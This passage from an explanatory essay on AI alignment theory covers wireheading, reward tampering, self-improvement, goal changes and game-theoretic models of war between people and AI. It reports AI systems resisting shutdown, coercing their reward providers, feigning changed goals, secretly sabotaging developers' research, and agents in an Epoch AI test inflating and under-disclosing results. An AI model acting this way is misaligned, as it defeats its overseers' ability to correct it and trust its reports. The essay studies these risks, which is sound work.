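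*The Problem with AIXI* discusses a practical remedy suggested by Marcus Hutter, who invented AIXI. A trainer watches the agent and lowers its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. This could teach it to leave anvils alone, but it might not teach it to avoid fire or floods, and the trainer would have to think of each danger in advance. One reader of the essay replied that small children also need adults to stop them from killing themselves. Bensinger agreed that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI eventually arrived at an idea of death, but he thought the important question was whether it ever would.

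With some help, AIXI might learn to avoid destroying itself. A proposal mentioned on the Alignment Forum would redefine how AIXI responds to a history containing actions it would not have chosen. Engineers could then interfere harmlessly with its hardware and let it see that its body no longer did what it had decided. AIXI could learn from this that damage to certain objects spoils its plans, and infer that dropping an anvil on them would spoil its plans permanently. It would not need to believe that those objects were doing its thinking.

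Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else. They prove that if someone picks its sequence of actions to confuse it, the agent can fail to learn even the very simple rule that each reward repeats its last action. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They are more hopeful about a version that can model agents like itself, but that version needs unlimited computing power.

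Self-knowledge can also lead an agent to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and looks for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it proves that taking the $5 pays better, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent could prove the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," it would take the $5. The second half of the statement would then be true because, in logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So the agent can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

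Nobody needs to build agents that reason like this, and a system trained on human writing has seen many descriptions of broken computers, so it is unlikely to drop an anvil on itself out of curiosity. Neyer described a more plausible mistake, in which an AI destroys something its hardware depends on because it does not fully understand its supply chain.

### Seizing the reward

An agent can defeat its makers' purpose while doing extremely well by its own standards. One way is "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of the signal that measures its success. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from other ways to exploit a reward. A program that circles endlessly in a video game to collect points exploits a poor scoring rule, but its score is accurate, whereas a program that writes a higher score into the computer's memory is wireheading.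 *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that similar effects have occurred in patients with electrodes in their brains.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine giving an agent a "delusion box", a device that can replace whatever the agent observes with anything it likes. They compare four ideal agents:

| What the agent wants | What it does with the box |
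|---|---|
| A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Observations that show it has reached a goal | Shows itself those observations |
| To predict what it will observe next | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| To learn about its environment | Mostly avoids the box, which can teach it nothing new |

The reward-seeker does not have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward the agent would get without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected reward from trying the box is at least P. The expected reward from ignoring it is at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would earn the full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore try the box if P is above 1/(2 − r), and may try it at lower values. If r is 0.5, for example, the agent will try the box if it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

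Whether an agent succeeds by faking its inputs depends on its final goal. If the goal is a high reward signal, faking the signal achieves it. If the goal is to have more paperclips in the world, a competent agent would see that faking the paperclip count leads to fewer paperclips. Bensinger writes in the discussion of his essay that an agent that values things outside its head won't hack itself to entertain happy delusions. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker uses the delusion box only because they define its goal in terms of what it observes.

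Developers may find it hard to teach an agent to care about the world rather than the reward signal. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives a large reward whenever its makers are satisfied and has to work out what satisfied them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. If it makes a paperclip and the reward arrives, that fits the hypothesis that paperclips matter and the hypothesis that only the reward matters equally well. The agent could test the two by sending itself a reward without making a paperclip, but a reward-seeker would count that test as a success. This shows only that an agent could learn the wrong goal, not that it would.

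A wireheading agent may not be harmless. Ring and Orseau point out that their reward-seeker can still reason and receive accurate information about the world. They then allow the environment to change the agent's code. In a simplified case, the agent gets the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact and nothing afterwards. Its best strategy is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive.

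Such an agent would have a strong reason to remove threats. If it faces a 1% chance each year that someone will switch it off, it can expect about 100 more years of reward, and cutting that risk to 0.1% raises the figure to about 1,000. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that when a person helps provide the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this to training a bear cub by rewarding it with fish, which can fail when the cub becomes a grizzly and understands its own strength.

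In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. That is plausible if the agent wants reward far into the future and is strong enough to defeat us. Cohen and colleagues discuss two possible remedies but have concerns about both. The agent could be made short-sighted, which would act much like a deadline, or risk-averse.

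### Doubling until nothing is left

An agent with accurate beliefs and a goal in the outside world can still ruin itself if it is willing to bet everything. Suppose it has one unit of what it wants and can bet as often as it likes. Each bet has a 51% chance of doubling what it has and a 49% chance of destroying the agent and everything it has made. The expected value of the first bet is 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 units, 2% more than the agent has now. If it values every unit equally, it should accept. If it wins, it faces the same choice with twice as much at stake, and should accept again.

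After ten bets, the agent's expected holding is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 units. Its chance of surviving is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840, and if it does survive, it has 1,024 units. After 100 bets, the expected holding is about 7.2 units, but the chance of survival is less than 1 in 10^29.

The agent can't solve this problem by planning ahead. A plan to stop after ten bets has a higher expected value than a plan to stop after nine, and a plan to stop after eleven is better still, so there is no best time to stop. Yet an agent that never stops will lose everything with probability 1, even though each decision to continue maximises expected utility. It would do better to commit to any fixed number of bets, although a larger number would always have a higher expected value.

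An agent like this is also "fanatical" about tiny probabilities. It will prefer a gamble to any guaranteed outcome, however small the chance of winning, if the prize is big enough. It would give up a guaranteed million paperclips for a 1 in 10^30 chance of 10^40, because that gamble yields 10^10 paperclips on average. A swindler could exploit this by promising the agent an astronomical number of paperclips in exchange for its factory, and the agent might accept even if it was almost certain that the promise was a lie.

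### Limits, caution and other people's lives

A limit on utility rules out this kind of fanaticism. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1 to the agent and losing everything is worth 0. If its present position is worth 0.6, it will refuse any all-or-nothing bet with less than a 60% chance of success, however large the prize. But a limit does little to restrain an agent that is still far below it. If the betting agent values each unit equally up to 100 and places no value on any beyond that, it keeps betting until it has 64 units. It then stops, because another win would be worth only 100 to it, and 0.51 × 100 is less than 64. It has about a 1.8% chance of getting that far, since it must win six times in a row.

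Risk aversion can stop the betting much sooner. If the agent's utility is the square root of the number of units it has, the first bet is worth 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for stopping. The agent would refuse that bet at every stage. But it would keep accepting bets with a 75% chance of doubling, and its chance of surviving ten of them is under 6%. It would also be fanatical, because its utility has no upper limit, although the prizes would have to be larger.

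An agent whose utility is the logarithm of what it has would never take a bet that could leave it with nothing. If it could bet part of what it has at the original odds, it would do best by betting 2% of it each time. An agent that has to bet its existence cannot stake only part of it.

If losing a bet would also cause human extinction, humanity has the same 1 in 840 chance as the agent of surviving ten bets. The agent could, for example, stake everything on an experiment that might destroy the planet or a war that might kill everyone. Most people would refuse even the first bet, because a second Earth would not be worth a 49% chance of losing the only one we have. A paperclip maximiser would count its lost future paperclips but give no weight to the eight billion deaths.

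Making the agent averse to losing paperclips would, like a quota, restrain it if it was likely to lose a fight with us. But if living with people carried a 5% risk of shutdown and getting rid of them carried only a 1% risk of failure, the cautious agent would have a reason to attack, because living with people would be the greater risk to its paperclips. To protect people, the agent would have to be cautious about human lives as well.

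Greater skill would improve the odds of each bet, but it would not give the agent a reason to stop. With a 99% chance of doubling on each bet, the agent has about a 90% chance of surviving ten bets and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand.

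## Would a capable agent build a more capable successor that might not share its goal?

An agent that creates a more capable successor, or turns itself into one, puts its goal at risk. The successor may achieve far more than the agent could, but if it has a different goal, it may take the agent's resources or destroy the agent.

Bostrom lists becoming more intelligent as an instrumental goal, so on the standard view nearly any agent that could improve itself would. Each improvement could make the next one easier, until nobody could control the result. In *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that present AI systems can't rebuild themselves at will because they understand the numbers inside their networks no better than people understand their own neurons. A later system might learn to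 edit those numbers, or design a different kind of AI that could understand itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect such an AI to fix only what it regards as flaws. If it had something like human curiosity, it might replace that with a more efficient way to calculate the value of new information. It would not regard its indifference to people as a flaw. This assumes that the AI could increase its abilities without accidentally changing its goal.

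### The successor as a rival

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI would often be unable to make a more capable successor share its goals, and would therefore have good reason not to build one. People have this worry about machines smarter than themselves, and he argues that an AI should have it too. In his example, a paperclip-making AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI begins to take apart the hardware the first one runs on, and destroys the first AI when it tries to intervene.

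Salib thinks it would be hard for an agent to solve this problem by giving its successor the same goal. If the goal is "as many paperclips as possible made by me", copying it creates a competitor, because "me" in the copy refers to the successor. He expects many AI systems to have goals of this kind, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

The successor might also learn a different goal from the same reward. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The developers would be pleased with the extra paperclips, but the first AI would have a powerful rival using metal for something it doesn't value.

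An AI can't easily identify the goal it learned, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret. It can copy the rule that determined its reward, which its developers wrote down, but a successor trained on that rule might learn a different goal. The AI would run the same risk if it retrained itself.

Salib probably overstates how much the AI's problem resembles ours. People can't copy a brain, so they train a network from scratch and hope it comes to share their goals. An AI could start with an exact copy of itself, which would already share its goal unless that goal refers to "me", and then change the copy as little as possible. That should improve its chances of building a successor that shares its goal, but doesn't guarantee it.

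### Which ability would come first?

Whether an AI would hold back depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk that a successor won't share its goal, and making sure that a successor does share it, which Salib calls alignment. He considers every order in which they could arrive:

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
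| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Risk, then the other two in either order | Waits until it can both build a successor and align it | Low |
| Alignment, then the other two in either order | Improves itself as soon as it can, without stopping | High |

Salib thinks AI systems will most likely learn to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment, because he expects them to solve easier problems before harder ones. To recognise the risk, an AI must know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expert skill in machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, only a few can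 improve the best systems, and nobody has solved alignment. When Salib wrote, the language model GPT-4 could explain the danger that one AI poses to another, but it wasn't much good at machine-learning research.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, provided the AI systems have a say. People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment first.

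In the table, Salib rates the danger as low if an AI recognises the risk, then learns alignment, and finally learns to improve itself. He rates it as high if the AI learns alignment before it recognises the risk. It is unclear why the two ratings differ, since in both cases the AI can already align a successor by the time it can build one, and so has no reason to wait.

Salib argues that the dangerous orderings are likely only in worlds that are safer for other reasons. People can already improve AI, so if alignment were easier than improvement, they would probably solve alignment soon. This is reassuring only if alignment is about as easy for people as it is for an AI that can start from a copy of itself. GPT-4's explanations are also only weak evidence of how an AI would act.

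### When is the gamble worthwhile?

Salib treats alignment as something an AI has either solved or not, but an agent doesn't need certainty to take a bet. Suppose it expects to achieve a fraction v of its goal without a successor. A successor that shared the goal would achieve a larger fraction w, and one that didn't would achieve none of it. If p is the probability that the successor shares the goal, building it is worth p × w, so the agent should go ahead only if:

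p > v/w

Suppose an agent expects to achieve 60% of its goal without a successor, and a successor that shared the goal would achieve all of it. The agent should build the successor only if it is more than 60% sure that the successor will share its goal. An agent that expects to achieve only 5% on its own needs to be just over 5% sure. Weak agents therefore have more reason to gamble than strong ones. Threatened agents also have more reason to gamble, because a threat lowers what they can expect to achieve. An agent that would achieve 60% of its goal if nobody interfered, but has a 90% chance of losing everything to a shutdown, can expect to achieve only 6%.

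A successor with a different goal might still do some good by the agent's standards. The AI that loves bending metal may see some value in the paperclips its successor casts. If such a successor achieved a fraction u of the agent's goal, p would have to exceed (v − u)/(w − u). With v at 0.6, w at 1 and u at 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

For an open-ended goal, the threshold can be tiny. A paperclip maximiser that could make a billion paperclips by itself, or 10^55 with a loyal successor, should build the successor if p, the probability that it would be loyal, is above 1 in 10^46. If those were its only choices, Salib's argument would not restrain it. But it could also wait, so v, the value of not building the successor now, has to include whatever it could achieve by waiting.

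Suppose that a successor built today has a 50% chance of sharing the agent's goal, that some years of research would raise this to 99%, and that a loyal successor would achieve the whole goal. If the agent has a 90% chance of getting through those years without interference, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for building now. If its chance of avoiding interference is only 10%, waiting is worth about 0.1, and the agent should build now.

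If the successor does share its maker's goal, it has more to lose than its maker had. Suppose an agent with a v of 0.05 can build a successor that would achieve 0.6, and that successor could build one that would achieve 1. If each considers only the next step, building is worthwhile for the agent when p is above about 0.08, but for its successor only when p is above 0.6.

People may not care much whether the successor shares the AI's goal. If the AI wants to bend metal and its successor wants to cast it, either could be disastrous for people, and the successor would be harder to stop. In Salib's argument, the AI's decision not to build a successor is what protects people.

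### Safer ways to improve

An AI could become more capable without designing a new mind. It could run on faster chips, use better software tools, or make temporary copies of itself to work on a problem. Humans improve themselves in similarly modest ways, such as taking medication or carrying a calculator, and don't usually worry about becoming someone else.

Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively safe improvement, but points out that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which would give people a chance to notice. A mind that ran at enormous speed might also develop new priorities, because everything around it would seem very slow. Copies might compete if each wanted to be the one bending metal, and large groups such as companies often behave in ways their members never intended. These are reasons for an AI to be careful, but they don't show that it would stop at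 human level.

The agent could also make changes one at a time and undo any that went wrong, but small risks add up. If each change has a 1% chance of altering the goal, the chance that the goal survives 100 changes is only about 37%. The agent can't rely on its later self to notice the problem and restore a backup, since a system with a new goal has reason to keep it. The old version would have to stay in charge and check the new one from outside. That could work as long as the old version could still understand and overpower the new one, and people's control of AI has the same limit.

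An AI might instead solve alignment, and Salib agrees that it would then have nothing to fear from improving itself. The AI might well solve alignment before people do, especially if it could have thousands of copies work on the problem. It could then pass on a goal that nobody intended, unchanged, to far more capable systems.

### Rivals and developers

An AI has less reason to be cautious if others are less cautious. If a rival is about to improve itself and take over, a careful AI can expect to achieve little by waiting, so building a risky successor looks more attractive. Races can push people into similar choices. Salib thinks AI systems might find it easier than people do to agree to hold back, because there would be only a few of them at first, they might be able to show one another their code, and exact copies could predict one another's decisions.

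Capable agents would also have a reason to stop people from building anything smarter, partly because developers tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. Salib suggests that the agents might corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or damage their hardware, and that this could save humanity from superintelligence. But an AI that secretly sabotages its developers is already out of their control, and it could use the same methods to resist attempts to correct its goal.

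Developers now decide whether to build a more capable system, and they use AI to help build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It adds that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. According to *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of the Import AI newsletter, the vast majority of people its author meets at leading AI companies now write code entirely through AI systems.

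Writing code is only part of research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a method that achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper did better but still fell short of its results.

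The test covered only one invention, so it can't show how the agents would do across AI research. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, though it notes that agents make progress on research tasks whose results are easy to check. Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast.

Both agents in the Epoch AI test inflated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which would make even a useless method look better by chance, and they barely disclosed this in their write-ups or didn't disclose it at all. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate. Either way, developers who let an AI build its successor could not rely on its account alone to know how the work had gone, and still less to know what the successor wanted.

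Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a law to slow this process down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days at first before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment.

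Forecasters expect such waits to cause only modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Using a model from the same forecasting group, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He calculates that the waits would add only 84 days even if six more generations of models came before the point of no return.

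Waiting could also give developers time to examine a new model before it shapes the next one. This extra time would make a successor more likely to share people's goals only if the developers' tests can reveal what the new model is trying to do.

### Changing a goal in order to serve it

An agent normally has reason to protect its current goal, because it judges any replacement by that goal. But sometimes adopting a different goal serves the current one better. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical paperclip maximiser of about human intelligence that expects its programmers to turn it off. If it promised to look after them, they would have no reason to believe it, since it would break the promise as soon as it safely could. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips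 and its programmers' desires, then makes its code easier to read so they can verify the change.

Suppose the original AI would make 100 units of paperclips if it survived, but has only a 10% chance of surviving. With a new goal, it would make 50 units if it survived and have a 90% chance of surviving. By its original standard, keeping the goal has an expected value of 10 units and changing it has an expected value of 45. Pretending to change would be better than either if the AI had more than a 45% chance of getting away with it, since it would then make 100 units.

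Changing its goal therefore makes sense for the AI only if it needs something from others and they can at least partly see what it wants. If it later becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it will no longer want to. In the story, the AI searches its own code for a hidden program that its earlier self might have left to restore the old goal.

Other deliberate changes would be less welcome to the people dealing with the agent. An agent that has to split $100 with someone could make itself hate receiving less than $80, and the other party might give in. If both parties did this, they would end up with nothing. Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies and so makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

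An agent that changes its goal for a sensible reason can later accept a second change that is disastrous by its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both products. A powerful AI that wants thumbtacks and opposes paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave them with 20 units of each product, while giving in would mean 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Giving in is better by their shared goal, so the former paperclip maximiser agrees to work against the only thing it originally wanted. It could have guarded against this by refusing in advance any later change that its original goal would oppose, but the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it.

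Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment. They accept a weaker form, on which each combination is possible in some environment, and Bostrom's thesis requires only the weaker form. For example, an AI that quickly became far stronger than everyone else would not need to win anyone's trust and could keep its narrow goal.

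Many equally strong AIs could face extreme pressure to change their goals. If resources were so scarce that falling slightly behind meant death, each AI would give up a little more of its original goal to become a more attractive ally. Eventually their goals might be almost identical, with hardly any weight left on paperclips or whatever else they originally wanted. They could all keep more of their original goals by agreeing to limit these changes, but each would gain by secretly exceeding the limit.

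## Can agents that each act rationally leave everyone worse off?

The AIs that kept giving up their goals to attract allies were in a trap, although none of them had made a mistake. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard example of such a trap, the prisoner's dilemma. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a version in which the police separately question two people about a crime they committed together:

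| | You confess | You stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| I confess | We each get 10 years | I go free, you get 12 years |
| I stay silent | I get 12 years, you go free | We each get 2 years |

Suppose you and I are prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. If you confess, I can cut my sentence from 12 years to 10 by confessing too. If you stay silent, confessing cuts my sentence from 2 years to nothing. Confessing saves me two years either way, and the same is true for you. If we each care only about our own sentence, we both confess and serve 10 years instead of the 2 we would serve if we both stayed silent. Cleverer prisoners would do no better, because there is no error in the reasoning. Game theorists call this result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither of us could do better by changing only our own choice.

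Parfit thinks that true prisoner's dilemmas between two people are rare, because they require that neither person's choice affect what the other does, then or later. A prisoner whose partner has violent friends, for example, has a good reason to stay silent. The arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to a true dilemma. Each country seemed better off developing new weapons whatever the other did, and if it could do so in secret, each had to decide without knowing the other's decision.

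### How self-interest can defeat itself

Parfit uses the dilemma to examine the theory that each person's rational aim is for their own life to go as well as possible. He calls a theory directly self-defeating if people who successfully follow it are certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if they hadn't successfully followed it. The self-interest theory can't be self-defeating in this way for one person alone, because it tells them to do whatever is best for them, but it can be for a group, as it is for the prisoners.

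A theory that gives everyone the same aim can't be directly self-defeating, even for a group. Suppose two agents want there to be as many paperclips as possible and don't care who makes them. If one can give up ten paperclips so that the other can make twenty more, both will want that to happen. They might still coordinate badly, such as by both digging mines when one should have built a factory. But if each wants as many paperclips as possible "made by me", the kind of goal Salib expects training to produce, they can end up like the prisoners, with each making fewer paperclips than if both had cooperated.

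A theory can also be indirectly self-defeating, when being the kind of agent who follows it makes people worse off even if they never choose badly. In one of Parfit's examples, a driver whose car has broken down in a desert at night offers a stranger a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. The driver never does anything they believe will be worse for them, and can't lie convincingly. They know they wouldn't pay once they were home, because paying would then be worse for them. The stranger can tell, and drives off without them. A driver who kept promises even when that was worse for them would have got home.

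Parfit doesn't think this refutes the self-interest theory, because under that theory the driver should become trustworthy if they can. *On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories*, a 2008 reply to Parfit, rejects a similar defence of moral theories. Whoever is right, a driver who can't change will spend the night in the desert. An AI that could rewrite its own goals might avoid this problem in a way most people can't, as in the story of the paperclip maximiser that came to care about its programmers.

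### When it pays to be irrational

One of Parfit's examples draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the owner opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses. If the owner refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that the threat is serious.

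The owner swallows a drug that causes a short period of extreme irrationality, and soon begs the robber to kill the children and continue the torture. Threats are now useless, so the robber's best option is to flee. The robber also has less reason to kill someone who seems too confused to write down a car's number plate. Taking the drug was rational, even though it makes the owner act irrationally.

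The drug works only because the robber can see its effects. A good enough actor could have got the same result without it. If the owner had gone mad without showing it, the drug would only have put the children in more danger. The trick also fails against an opponent who has used it first. If the robber had already taken a drug that made them carry out every threat, the owner's madness would not have protected the family.

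Being more rational can therefore hurt an agent when others can see and exploit its rationality. If everyone knows an agent will give in to a threat whenever resisting would be worse for it, others have a reason to threaten it. A sufficiently rational agent would see this problem and might make itself unable to give in, like the agent splitting $100 that made itself hate receiving less than $80.

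### Why rational parties fight wars

War looks irrational because it destroys things that both sides want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why the two sides don't agree beforehand to something like the expected result and save themselves the cost of fighting. Suppose that A would win a war with probability p, that the winner takes everything, and that the war would destroy a fraction d of what they are fighting over. Then:

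Value of war to A = p × (1 − d)

Value of war to B = (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If war would destroy a fraction d of what two sides are fighting over, the shares they can expect from fighting add up to only 1 − d, so there is always a way to divide the whole that both prefer to war. For example, if each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20%, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than 40%.

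Fearon argues that the lack of a world government, a common explanation for war, explains why states can fight but not why they fail to find the better deal. He thinks private information could explain that failure, since each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't. If both sides in the example believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% from war, and no split can give them both that much. They could try to correct each other's estimates, but a weak side has a reason to pretend to be strong, so neither can simply believe what the other says.

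Another explanation is that one side would later have a reason to break the deal. A country that is growing stronger may promise not to use its future strength, but there may be nobody to enforce the promise. Finally, the two sides may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a throne. Fearon finds this less convincing, because rivals can usually compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots.

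Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisible stakes are really a problem of commitment. For instance, two princes could toss a coin for the throne, but the loser might go to war anyway. Powell also thinks that private information is often a poor explanation of long wars. That seems right, since each side should learn a good deal about the other's strength from years of fighting. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* add the cost of peace as another cause of war. If two countries would have to stay heavily armed forever to keep the peace, one war might be cheaper.

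Fearon's theory doesn't cover irrational leaders or leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the harm, though he considers the second group very important in practice. The theory can therefore explain how rational opponents might end up at war, but it doesn't establish how many wars began that way.

### Would people and AI systems go to war?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong for systems in between.

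Humans and AIs would both find it hard to estimate their chances of winning a war against each other. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a probability of victory, and there are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from. Biological weapons might have no effect on software. People might also greatly overestimate their chances by assuming that machines will always obey them.

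The balance of power would also keep changing, perhaps very quickly. Suppose people and an AI divide one unit of resources in each of two rounds. A war destroys a fifth of the resources, and if it happens in the first round, the winner takes what is left in both rounds. People have a 90% chance of winning in the first round, but only a 10% chance in the second.

War now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 units to people, but peace is worth at most 1.28, so people attack. Even if peace gave them the whole unit in the first round, they could expect no more than 0.28 in the second, because the AI could get 0.72 by fighting. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave people 1.6 units over the two rounds and the AI 0.4, since war in the first round is worth only 0.16 to the AI. But the AI couldn't be trusted to keep that deal, because it would do better to fight in the second round.

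If people's chance of winning fell only to 60%, they could count on at least 0.48 units in the second round. The AI could then give them 1.48 units in total by letting them have everything in the first round, and they would have no reason to attack. This supports Goldstein's proposal to limit how quickly AI capabilities grow. Compromise over an off switch or a right to self-improvement would be harder, because any deal about these would change the balance of power.

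Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have often respected conspicuous boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians, partly because both sides have civilians to lose. An AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be in our cities. He suggests creating similarities between the two sides, for example by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica. He also proposes including them in democratic politics.

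Some of these remedies might increase the danger they are meant to reduce, because they would make AI systems more powerful. The analysis also treats humanity and AI as two sides, but AI systems with different goals might fear one another more than they fear people. Present AI systems are hard to understand, as Goldstein says, but software may be easier to inspect than a foreign government. If people learned to read an AI's plans from its neural network, private information might become less of a problem than it is between states.

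### Could legal rights for AI keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law would put people and misaligned AI systems of moderate power in a prisoner's dilemma. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ even partly from its own, so the system has good reason to resist, and the government would probably take the company's side. To "attack" here means to try to disable the other side permanently. The payoffs are illustrative:

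| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Threats of punishment would do little to deter the AI, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down would benefit the AI at people's expense, so the AI would have reason to fear that people would revoke it. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other either, since there might be no courts left to enforce it after a successful attack.

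Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. If a trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, which is more than either could gain from a successful attack.

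They support this with evidence that trade promotes peace between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but the people in such studies couldn't copy themselves or become many times more capable within a few years.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade yields more than attacking, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Suppose each side decides at the start whether to trade or attack. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure the other won't attack. If trade is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. The gains from trade therefore have to be well above 5,000 before peace is at all secure. Salib and Goldstein think the law could also help by showing the AI that people intend to cooperate.

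Their model gives future trades the same weight as present ones. They say discounting the future would generally only increase the number of trades needed, but if the discounting is heavy enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the whole series is worth only 3,000 on average, which is less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, however long the two sides hope to keep trading.

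The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although thousands of trades would give each side more to steal. Trade might also shift the balance of power. An AI that spent its earnings on computing power would become more dangerous over time, which would give people a reason to attack early, as in the two-round example. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems should keep their rights only as long as they don't use their wealth to increase their ability to harm people. That would help if people could detect violations and still had the power to punish them.

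People would also need something to sell. Suppose an AI can do 1,000 units of research or repair ten servers in an hour, and a person can repair one server in an hour. The AI is better at both, but if it hires people for ten hours to repair ten servers, it gains an hour for research. It comes out ahead if it pays them less than 100 units' worth of research an hour. But Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if the energy that keeps people alive is worth more to the AI than their work, or if the AI could defeat us while giving up almost nothing.

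The proposal is most plausible for a period when AI systems could do people great harm but could not be confident of winning. It may be unnecessary for an AI whose goals differ only slightly from ours, because such an AI might gain far less than 5,000 by destroying us.

### Do language models cooperate?

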